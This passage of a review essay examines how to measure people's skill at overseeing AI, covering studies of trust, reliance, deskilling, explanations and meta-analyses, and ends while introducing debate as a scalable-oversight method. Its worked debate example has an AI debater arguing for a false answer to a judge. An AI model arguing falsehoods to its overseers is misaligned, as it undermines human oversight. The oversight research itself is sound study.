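Eye tracking gave contradictory results. Overall, participants made fewer eye fixations per minute when they caught a defect than when they missed one (147 against 167). But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish caught from missed defects.

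Even final correctness, the most direct of these measures, mixes the ability to recognise defects with the ability to repair them. Participants recognised 30 defects but failed to repair four of them, and they repaired two others without a check aimed at the defect. If an overseer's job is to stop faulty work and send it back, those four unrepaired defects should count as caught.

The link between behavioural and effective oversight exists partly by definition, because the researchers judged checks by whether they could expose the planted defect. It is also difficult to judge what a participant was trying to test, and two coders agreed on 75% of the sample they both classified.

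A more independent comparison would test the same people in two formats that have little in common. They could accept or reject a series of AI outputs and write reviews of other outputs, which experts would grade without knowing the first score. Noise in the two scores would weaken the correlation between them, so it might be only moderate even if both tests are valid.

### Trust is not reliance, and neither is skill

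Many studies draw conclusions about how people use an AI from measures of how much they trust it. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue for distinguishing trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers should measure with questionnaires, and reliance is behaviour, which they can observe.

Two experiments on explanations for AI output had results that look contradictory only because both studies called their measure trust. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the AI's prediction. Some explanations raised this share. Cheng and colleagues asked people to work out how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. They measured trust with a survey and found that explanations had no effect on it.

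People may follow an AI they distrust because they are busy, or ignore one they trust because they are confident in their own answer. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. They argue from theory and a few examples, and do not establish how often trust and reliance diverge.

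Neither measure shows whether someone can tell right output from wrong. High trust is reasonable if an AI is right 99% of the time but dangerous if it is right 60% of the time. To show that a skill score measures something other than trust, an experimenter could tell half the participants that the AI came from a leading laboratory and the other half that the same AI was a student project. Trust should differ between the groups, and perhaps response bias (c) as well, but sensitivity (d') should not.

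A valid questionnaire may measure something other than overseer skill. Attig and colleagues tested their two rating scales in three studies with 409 people, using a card game, a language model and a decision-support system. Both scales distinguished better cooperation partners from worse ones. This is good evidence that the scales measure how cooperative a partner seems, but not that people who rate a partner highly catch its mistakes.

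An older experiment, reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), shows how badly ratings can mislead. Participants saw photographs of meals and were asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time explained its answer either by listing the ingredients it had recognised or by showing four similar meals.

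Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, ingredient lists and similar meals, most preferred the lists and trusted the AI more with them. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals and 48% with the lists. When the AI was right, they answered correctly 78% of the time with the similar meals and 81% with the lists. If an answer that matches the AI's counts as accepting its advice, d', which measures how well people distinguished right advice from wrong, was about 1.10 with the similar meals and 0.83 with the lists. The better results on AI errors therefore did not come from scepticism alone. Each person saw only about three AI errors with each explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

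They also ran a proxy task, a common test at the time, in which participants predict what the AI will decide. The 183 participants were 64% accurate with both kinds of explanation, and this time they preferred and trusted the explanations that showed similar meals. People have to study the explanation to do a proxy task, but they can ignore it when making their own decisions.

The researchers then asked 11 people to think aloud while making real decisions, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. But they were also mostly graduate students, while the earlier participants were online workers, which may explain the difference instead. If talking was the cause, asking overseers to explain their reasoning may change the behaviour under study.

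### Predicting catches of new errors

A useful score should predict who will catch errors that weren't used to build the test. An experimenter could score a group of overseers and, some months later, have them check output from a different AI that contains natural errors. The score should predict their d' on the new output better than solo accuracy, years of experience or trust does. If the score doesn't improve predictions beyond solo accuracy, a test without AI would have worked just as well.

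The coding experiment allows a small version of this test, because each participant faced one silent defect per round. The published counts imply that 6 of the 10 people who caught the first defect also caught the second, compared with 12 of the 25 who missed the first. The correlation is about 0.11, so catching one defect only weakly predicts catching the next.

If the correlation of 0.11 between single trials is accurate, a test would need about 33 silent defects per person to reach a reliability of 0.80. At the participants' average pace, that would take more than four hours. The estimate is very uncertain because, with only 35 people, the true correlation could be from about −0.2 to 0.4. The defects also differed greatly in difficulty, which weakens the correlation.

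### Tests without the AI

A test without the AI measures what people can do on their own. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students mathematics practice problems and then an exam without notes or AI. During practice, one randomly chosen group had a ChatGPT-like interface to GPT-4. Another had a version that used teacher input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only the textbook and their notes.

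| Group | Practice grades compared with control | Exam grades compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | about the same |

Both AI groups got much higher practice grades than the control group, but neither did better on the exam. The exam result for the tutor version comes from Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Bastani and colleagues attribute the ordinary chat group's lower exam grades to students using the AI as a crutch. Random assignment makes it likely that the chat interface caused the lower grades. However, the exam came straight after the practice, so the result does not show whether the loss lasts, and the students were still learning the subject.

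For trained professionals, the evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks suspected polyps on the screen, and the clinics switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The score was the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous.

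The Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues had three phases, before the AI, with it and after its removal.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% before the AI tool arrived to 22.4% afterward, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Someone who looked only at the later months might conclude that the AI helped, because the detection rate was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it. Chance could explain that gap, and both rates were below the earlier 28.4%.

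Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI tools for colonoscopy, because doctors in the unaided group may have lost skill by using AI on other patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this claim is hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in those trials had used AI before.

The fall in Poland may have other causes. The country suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the clinics introduced the AI tool to 1,382 afterwards. Doctors may have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent on each examination. The patients also differed between the two periods. Adjusting for recorded differences barely changed the result, but it can't account for unrecorded ones.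 Detection with AI was also somewhat below the earlier level, as one would expect if the patients or the workload had changed.

In Norway, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their odds before it was introduced (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a fall as large as the one in Poland, where the odds ratio was 0.69. But the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had also gained more than a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

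*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better examinations later, though the study included only six doctors.

A clear loss of unaided skill would not show that people had become worse at checking an AI. When the tool was off, the Polish doctors searched for adenomas with no AI marks to judge. Checking the tool means dismissing its marks on harmless tissue and noticing adenomas it failed to mark. A doctor could become worse at searching alone but better at knowing which marks to ignore. A student who solves equations perfectly may accept a fluent but wrong solution without reading it. The skills of doing a task and checking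 it overlap most when checking means redoing the work, as it did for the participants who verified Magentic-UI's answers by searching the web themselves.

After participants have worked with an aid for a period, an experimenter can test both skills by removing it and having them solve some new problems alone and judge a mix of right and wrong AI answers to others. If only their solo accuracy had fallen, they would struggle to take over from a failed AI but could still supervise a working one. A lower d' on the AI answers would be evidence that their oversight had become worse, provided the AI was the same and its errors were equally difficult.

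### Do the tasks resemble real oversight?

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that studies of clinical AI depend too much on measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. Doctors may follow only part of a recommendation, and a wrong diagnosis from the AI may prompt them to order a test that leads to a better outcome. An experiment that scores only agreement with the diagnosis would miss this benefit or count it as harm.

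The setting matters too. A tool shown beside every case in a study may appear in the hospital only after the doctor has placed an order, when it is of little use. Doctors may also use the tool's explanations for purposes the study does not measure, such as justifying a decision to colleagues. Sivaraman and colleagues propose having radiologists write their diagnoses in free text, as they do for real patients, and measuring how an AI affects the rest of the radiologists' work.

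Sivaraman and colleagues' position paper does not test whether more realistic studies reach different conclusions, although the meal experiment shows that changing the task can reverse people's preferences. Simple tasks are also easier to score. When people accept or reject outputs with known answers, an experimenter can calculate d' and c. Free text needs graders, who will sometimes disagree and may share the AI's mistakes. Some real oversight is also a yes-or-no decision, such as approving an agent's next action. And a tool that helps doctors talk to colleagues may be valuable without making them better at catching its errors. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of reliance, but they warn against applying results from one role of an AI to another.

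Realistic software and cases would not be enough to make participants behave as they do at work. One participant in the coding experiment said that the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. Another saw the first-round results, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully after that. Laboratory results may therefore understate some people's vigilance at work and overstate others'.

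A field test could measure how well laboratory scores predict overseers' performance at work. With the overseers' agreement, an organisation could plant a few faulty outputs in their ordinary work, with a safeguard to stop any they missed. Planted errors can make people more alert, so they should be rare. If the overseers with the highest laboratory scores also caught the most planted errors, the organisation would have reason to use the laboratory test to choose overseers.

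## Null results on explanations and advice, re-examined

If an explanation makes no difference in an experiment without a positive control, readers can't tell directly whether any aid would have changed the score. They can still learn a good deal by asking three questions about the published numbers.

- Could the score have moved? If the AI is far better than the people, or makes very few errors, even a large gain in skill may barely affect joint accuracy.
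- Did opposite effects cancel? An explanation that makes people accept more advice helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong, and the total can stay the same.
- Does a measure of discrimination show a change? If discrimination is as flat as joint accuracy, the null is probably real.

Most of the experiments below date from 2018 to 2021, and most used small classifiers. Current models' errors may be harder or easier to spot, but the same arithmetic applies to the scores.

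### When the AI is far better than people

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
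| The AI's answer and a heatmap of influential words | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (AI alone) | 87.0% |

Every group did worse than the AI alone, so none achieved complementarity. Almost any overseer would have failed this test. By the formula for joint accuracy, to beat this AI, a person who is right 51.1% of the time must adopt more than 84% of the correct advice that contradicts them, even if they never adopt wrong advice. If they adopt 90%, they must also reject almost two-thirds of the wrong advice. People in the ten datasets from *Beyond AI advice* adopted only 34% of the correct advice.

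Guo and colleagues compared the participants with a perfectly rational decision-maker and similarly concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity. Even that decision-maker would have gained very little from having people's own answers as well as the AI's.

The opposite caution applies to the heatmaps, whose 10.6-point accuracy gain may overstate how well they helped participants judge the AI's recommendations. Participants with heatmaps followed 78.7% of the recommendations. Given their accuracy, this implies that they followed about 79% of the right ones and 74% of the wrong ones, for a d' of only 0.18. Following 78.7% at random would have given 71.2% accuracy, almost as high as theirs.

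Other conditions also suggest that accuracy rose mainly because people followed the AI more. Participants followed it more often when random words were highlighted than when none were. Telling them, falsely, that the AI was right only 50% of the time still made them more accurate than telling them nothing about its accuracy. When the researchers added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", the rate of following fell by about 10% and accuracy by about 7%. With an AI that is right 87% of the time, each additional point of indiscriminate following raises accuracy by 0.74 points, so the change in following can explain the change in accuracy.

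The one sign of better discrimination comes from Guo and colleagues, who found that the true accuracy statement and the heatmaps led to similar reliance loss, but that discrimination loss was smaller with the statement. It is not obvious why, since the statement was the same for every review. Perhaps it led people to disagree only on the reviews they felt sure about.

### When the AI and people are equally good

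Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same problem in earlier research. In every study they tabulated, the AI would have done better without the person. They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

The study recruited 1,626 people and analysed about 100 in each condition. Some participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, a task on which the AI was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), on which the AI was right 65% of the time. All the assisted groups saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short argument for the LSAT questions. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right.

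All the assisted groups achieved complementarity, but explanations did not reliably improve accuracy. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when participants saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the interface also highlighted the reasons for the answer (p = 0.24). Differences on the other tasks were not significant either.

The explanation could have changed accuracy on the beer task. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% interval of about −2.5 to +0.6 points for its effect. If people had overridden ten percentage points more of the AI's wrong recommendations, accuracy would have risen by 1.6 points, which is above that interval. The data therefore count against an increase in overriding of that size, unless people also overrode more of the right recommendations.

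On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out. Explanations also made people follow more of the AI's recommendations. With an 84%-accurate AI, following ten percentage points more of the recommendations at random would raise accuracy by 6.8 points. Since people followed more recommendations without becoming more accurate, they chose no better which ones to follow, and perhaps slightly worse.

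The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues supports the null result for explanations on the LSAT questions, the only task from the experiment that they examined. They found no significant drop in discrimination loss or reliance loss when people saw explanations, so the null result also holds on a more suitable measure than joint accuracy. They tested for a difference and not for equivalence, so a modest gain remains possible.

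Their results challenge Bansal and colleagues' suspicion that the null result arose because people relied on the AI too much. Participants did rely on it more than a rational decision-maker would, but this caused very little of their loss. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The overfitted benchmark probably overstates that loss, but it affects the comparison between explanations less, because it applied to every condition.

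The book reviews are a harder case because explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were easy to recognise, since most people got those reviews right without help, and that participants learned to be wary after seeing a few. If accuracy on the other reviews stayed the same, a five-point gain on the AI's errors would add only 0.8 points overall. An experiment as precise as the one on beer reviews would detect a gain that small less than one time in five. There could therefore have been some real improvement on the book reviews despite the null result.

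The comparison group was also hard to outperform, because people who saw only the AI's confidence already had a good clue to where its mistakes were. On each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. The experiment therefore tested whether explanations help people who can see a useful confidence score, and the answer might be different for people who can't.

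Bansal and colleagues tried to use this clue in an adaptive explanation, which gave reasons for both answers when the AI's confidence was low and for one answer when it was high. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but were no more accurate. They still liked some of the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% called the AI useful when it came with adaptive explanations written by a person, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence.

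### Explanations of predictions about people

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, gave 300 people 50 profiles each. Half predicted whether a person had a high income, and the other half predicted whether a defendant had reoffended within two years. The AI was correct about 84% of the time on the income task and about 69% of the time on the reoffending task. On each task, one group saw no AI prediction, another saw the prediction, and a third saw the prediction and a simple rule that explained it. Everyone got feedback after each answer.

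In Alufaisan and colleagues' study, people with the AI's prediction did better on the income task than people without it, but the explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, none of the groups differed. Alufaisan and colleagues argue that neither low statistical power nor a ceiling on scores accounts for the explanations' lack of effect.

That argument is stronger for reoffending than for income. Suppose an explanation made people override 20 percentage points more of the AI's wrong predictions and changed nothing else. Accuracy would rise by 6.2 points on the reoffending task and 3.2 points on the income task, because the AI made fewer errors about income. If scores varied in every group as much as they did among unaided people on the reoffending task, the experiment would have a better than 90% chance of detecting the 6.2-point gain, but only about a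 40% chance of detecting the other. (These figures ignore the correction for multiple comparisons, which lowers both.)

Alufaisan and colleagues also counted separately how often people followed the AI's right and wrong predictions. People followed the right ones more often, so they could tell them apart to some extent. The explanation did not significantly change this difference, or how often people followed the AI overall. On reoffending, ten people without explanations beat the AI's accuracy, compared with three who had them. The null result there is probably real.

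On the income task, people who saw explanations were more accurate than people with no AI (p < 0.001). Without the group that saw only the AI's prediction, researchers could easily have credited the explanation with a gain that came from the prediction.

The later bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. No style of explanation improved any form of reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations with example photographs even increased reliance on wrong advice, although they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand. For examples and highlighted features together, the average RAIR and RSR imply a d' of about 0.6, compared with 1.0 for advice alone. These estimates are crude because they treat RSR as 1 minus the false-alarm rate and rest on very few trials per person, but they don't suggest that the reliance measures hid an improvement.

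### Seeing the advice first

Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton (2021) tested whether people anchor on an algorithm's risk assessment. Participants in their online experiment read a defendant's profile, estimated the probability of re-arrest and gave a yes-or-no prediction. One group saw the algorithm's assessment with the profile, while another made its own prediction first and could then revise it. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or in either type of error.

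Guo and colleagues suggest that this similarity is misleading. Always following the better of person and algorithm would have earned the group that saw the advice at once a slightly higher payoff than the group that predicted first. Since the two groups scored the same, the group that saw the advice at once had made slightly worse use of its own judgment and the algorithm's advice. When Guo and colleagues split the losses, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought people's reliance closer to the best level without helping them tell when the algorithm was right.

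Part of the null result may thus come from effects that offset each other. However, separating them requires knowing when a person's own answer differed from the algorithm's, and people who saw the advice from the start never gave an independent answer. The calculation has to use a substitute for that answer, and the resulting differences were small.

The yes-or-no score may also have been too coarse. If advice moves someone's estimate from 20% to 35%, their prediction probably stays "no". Guo and colleagues found that people with advice did better than people alone on the probability task, but about the same on the yes-or-no task. An experimenter who recorded only yes-or-no answers could have missed the benefit of the advice.

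### Risk scores in a real court

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran an experiment on actual bail hearings, where the judge can release the defendant without a deposit or set cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores a defendant's risk of missing court, of committing a new crime and of committing a new violent crime, and a formula turns these scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the tool's output.

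*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) set out a framework for evaluating algorithmic advice to human decision-makers. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner et al., 2024) then analysed a slightly updated set of interim data, with 1,891 cases, and found no significant change in the judge's rate of wrong decisions.

Measuring that rate is difficult because nobody knows how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved if released without it. With random assignment, researchers can still calculate the difference in unnecessary bail decisions between the two groups, though not the total in either. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, and the judge releases 610 people who then behave well when the tool's output is available, and 600 when it is not. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would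 behave well if released, so the tool must have spared about ten people an unnecessary cash bail.

The judge did respond to the tool.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge releases when the tool recommends cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge sets cash bail when the tool recommends release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

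The overall rate of cash bail barely changed because two shifts cancelled out. When given the tool, the judge was stricter with defendants the tool flagged and more lenient with the others. Measuring only the overall rate would have hidden both shifts.

Still, agreement rose by only 5.6 points, so the error rate would have fallen by 5.6 points if every additional agreement had replaced a wrong decision with a right one. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published counts, extends about 5 to 7 points on either side of the estimate, or somewhat less after adjusting for differences between cases. The experiment could therefore have missed even a large improvement in the decisions that the tool changed, unless the judge changed many more decisions than the agreement rate suggests.

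The tool was also of little use. On its own, it would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Even the best rule the researchers found for choosing when to show the tool's output would have lowered the error rate for new crimes by only about 1 percentage point.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined how often the judge rightly overrode the tool, which comes closer to measuring how well the judge distinguished between defendants. They again found no sign of improvement. The experiment is good evidence that this tool did not transform bail decisions, but it can't show whether the judge became slightly better at distinguishing between defendants.

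### Two accounts of why explanations fail

If many of these nulls are real, the effort of checking may explain them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. In their view, earlier studies mostly used explanations that took about as much effort to check as the task itself. For example, reading an argument for an LSAT answer may take about as much work as answering the question.

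Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, they accepted wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, explanations reduced this over-reliance. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand, and participants also relied less on wrong advice when a right answer paid more.

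The harder mazes are a kind of positive control for the easy ones. Explanations changed the score on the harder mazes, so the null result on the easy mazes is probably real, unless people accepted so little wrong advice there that the amount could hardly fall further.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues instead that explanations help only if they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow this, whatever the explanation. A person can easily check a highlighted path through a maze. Highlighted words in a film review don't settle whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may praise the special effects and still hate the film. No explanation can verify a prediction that someone will reoffend, since the outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

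They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification. The human-AI team achieved complementarity in all five cases where it did, but not in 21 of the 24 where it didn't. In the remaining three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, the team achieved complementarity both with and without explanations.

This pattern is less conclusive than it looks. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. They also judged success by complementarity, so their table counts Lai and Tan's experiment as a failure, even though almost no explanation could have achieved complementarity there.

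The two accounts mostly agree. Fok and Weld count the maze studies among their five successes, and they accept that an explanation can help by making an answer easier to verify, even if people still can't verify it completely. The accounts differ most on tasks where people can't verify the answer. If an experimenter paid more for correctly predicting reoffending, Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect people to put in more effort and accept wrong advice less often. Fok and Weld would expect the explanation to remain useless, because extra effort still wouldn't let people verify the answer.

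Fok and Weld also suggest a test that holds the task constant, in which participants say which of three exits from a maze is closest. They predict that showing only the path to the AI's chosen exit won't produce complementarity, because people can't compare it with the alternatives, but that showing the shortest path to each exit will.

Neither account attributes the null results to the score. Both predict that an explanation won't improve discrimination between right and wrong advice unless it gives people something they can easily check, which fits the results on LSAT questions and reoffending. But the maze studies don't fully measure discrimination. Casolin and colleagues object that this line of research looked only at over-reliance and did not compare people's decisions with what they would have decided alone. People could accept less wrong advice by becoming more sceptical of all advice.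 Better discrimination is the more likely cause because a highlighted path is so easy to check, but showing this requires evidence that people did not also reject more right advice.

### What pooling can repair

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, which makes small effects easier to detect. Ten experiments, each as precise as the one on beer reviews, would together have about a 90% chance of detecting a 0.8-point gain. But a meta-analysis can't fix a problem that all the experiments share, such as a score that doesn't change with skill.

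*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people did better with explained AI advice than alone, but no better than with AI advice without explanations. The income task in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment showed the same pattern.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest synthesis, combining 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

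Human-AI teams did better than either people or the AI alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The teams' gain over people working alone was larger when the AI was the stronger partner.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the formula for joint accuracy produces much the same pattern even if people adopt right and wrong advice at fixed rates. The table below shows the trained person from the worked example, who is right 70% of the time when working alone and always adopts 60% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice.

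| AI accuracy | Joint accuracy | Compared with the person alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72.4% | +2.4 points | +2.4 points |
| 70% | 76.3% | +6.3 points | +6.3 points |
| 80% | 80.2% | +10.2 points | +0.2 points |
| 90% | 84.1% | +14.1 points | −5.9 points |

As the AI improves, this person gains more from its advice but falls further short of the AI's own performance. An average over such experiments therefore depends largely on which AIs the researchers chose.

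One of Vaccaro and colleagues' examples does show that people discriminated between good and bad AI advice. In a bird classification task, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Accepting the AI's advice at random would have given a score between 73% and 81%, so people must have chosen well when to accept it. In a similar experiment with fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. Accepting about 78% of the advice at random would have produced the same result, so that score is no evidence of discrimination.

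Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations made no significant difference to how teams compared with their better member, and they suggest that researchers may want to give explanations less attention. But the finding doesn't establish whether explanations improve skill. It compares experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AIs, and the results varied far more than chance would predict (I² = 97.7%, the share of the variation that chance does not explain). If explanations make people accept more advice, both right and wrong, as on the beer reviews, the two effects can cancel out in every experiment and therefore in the average.

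A better synthesis would pool hit rates and false-alarm rates separately, or pool the individual trials, but many researchers don't publish the data this requires. The synthesis would also need to account for the number of questions in each experiment. Some studies in the meta-analysis used 500 images and others 15, but the weights reflect only how much scores varied between participants.

### Feedback and learning

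People may also need time to learn when an AI is reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The typical experiment had a single session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback.

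| Condition | Effects | Team compared with the better of person and AI (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

On this evidence, explanations may help only when people can find out whether the AI was right. If so, the null results from experiments without feedback would be real, but we could learn little from them about overseers who have worked with an AI for months.

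The evidence is only correlational, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, because none of the experiments randomized whether people received feedback. The direction of the results did stay the same when the researchers controlled separately for each factor that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered.

Randomised comparisons of explanations are less encouraging. Bansal et al. and Alufaisan et al. both gave feedback after every answer, and in both experiments people with explanations did no better than people without them. Bansal et al. also matched the AI's accuracy to people's, so teams beat both the person alone and the AI alone, with or without explanations. A few experiments like that could produce the pattern in the table, making explanations with feedback look effective even if feedback doesn't make explanations useful.

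Feedback could also raise joint accuracy without improving discrimination. In three studies with trial-by-trial data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a better AI when they had informative signals. Siding with the AI can't alone raise a team above the AI's level, so a reliably positive g would be evidence of discrimination. But the interval for explanations with feedback still includes zero.

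An experiment could settle the matter by randomly assigning people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback, and comparing the groups' d' in the last third of trials. A final block without feedback would show whether people had learned to recognise the AI's errors.

### Sorting the nulls

In the table below, "artifact" means that the score would have been about the same even if people had been considerably more skilled, but it doesn't mean that they were skilled.

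| Null result | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan: no team beat the AI | Probably an artifact | People alone were at chance and the AI was right 87% of the time |
| Vaccaro and colleagues: teams fell short when the AI was better than people | Probably an artifact | The same handling of advice looks worse as the AI improves |
| Bansal and colleagues: explanations on beer reviews | Probably real | People followed the AI more but were no more accurate |
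| Bansal and colleagues: explanations on LSAT questions | Probably real | Discrimination loss did not fall significantly |
| Alufaisan and colleagues: explanations on reoffending | Probably real | The AI made enough errors for a gain to show, and following of right and wrong advice did not change |
| Casolin and colleagues: styles of explanation | Probably real | Explanations changed behaviour, but not for the better |
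| Vasconcelos and colleagues: explanations on easy mazes | Probably real | Explanations did reduce over-reliance on harder mazes |
| Bansal and colleagues: explanations on book reviews | Undecidable | People did better on the AI's errors, but these were too few to affect the total |
| Alufaisan and colleagues: explanations on income | Undecidable | The experiment would probably have missed a useful gain |
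| Fogliato and colleagues: seeing the advice first | Undecidable | Small effects may have offset each other, and one group gave no answer of its own |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues: risk scores in court | Undecidable | The tool changed too few decisions for a gain to show |
| Vaccaro and colleagues: explanations across experiments | Undecidable | The pooled score does not separate right advice from wrong |

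## Experiments in which people judge AI systems that know more

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot do or check directly. In most of the experiments so far, though, people could attempt the task without the AI. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as one solution in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less informed judge picks one. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it.

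The standard score in these experiments is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the right answer. It has the same weakness as joint accuracy, because it also depends on who argues, what they reveal and how often they argue for the right answer.

### One round of a debate

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters can read a long story but the judge can't. Suppose a captain in the story turns his ship around, and the judge must decide whether he did so because he took a bribe or because a passenger was sick. The correct answer is that a passenger was sick.

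The judge starts at 50% for each answer. Each debater then writes an opening statement of up to 750 characters without seeing the other's. Up to 250 of those characters can be quotations, which the software marks as genuine. The bribery debater quotes a line in which the captain pockets an envelope, and the other quotes the ship's doctor asking for a hospital. The judge now thinks bribery is 70% likely, asks about the envelope and accepts a small penalty for another round. The bribery debater points out that the captain gave the order just after he took the envelope. The opponent quotes the next sentence, in which the captain opens it and finds a letter from his daughter. The judge lowers the probability of bribery to 10% and ends the debate.

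The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge continued. Here the score is log₂(0.9) − 0.05, or about −0.20. Stopping after the opening statements would have given log₂(0.3), or about −1.74. In a consultancy with only the bribery debater, the judge would have had to think to ask what was in the envelope, and the consultant could have avoided the question.

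### The early results

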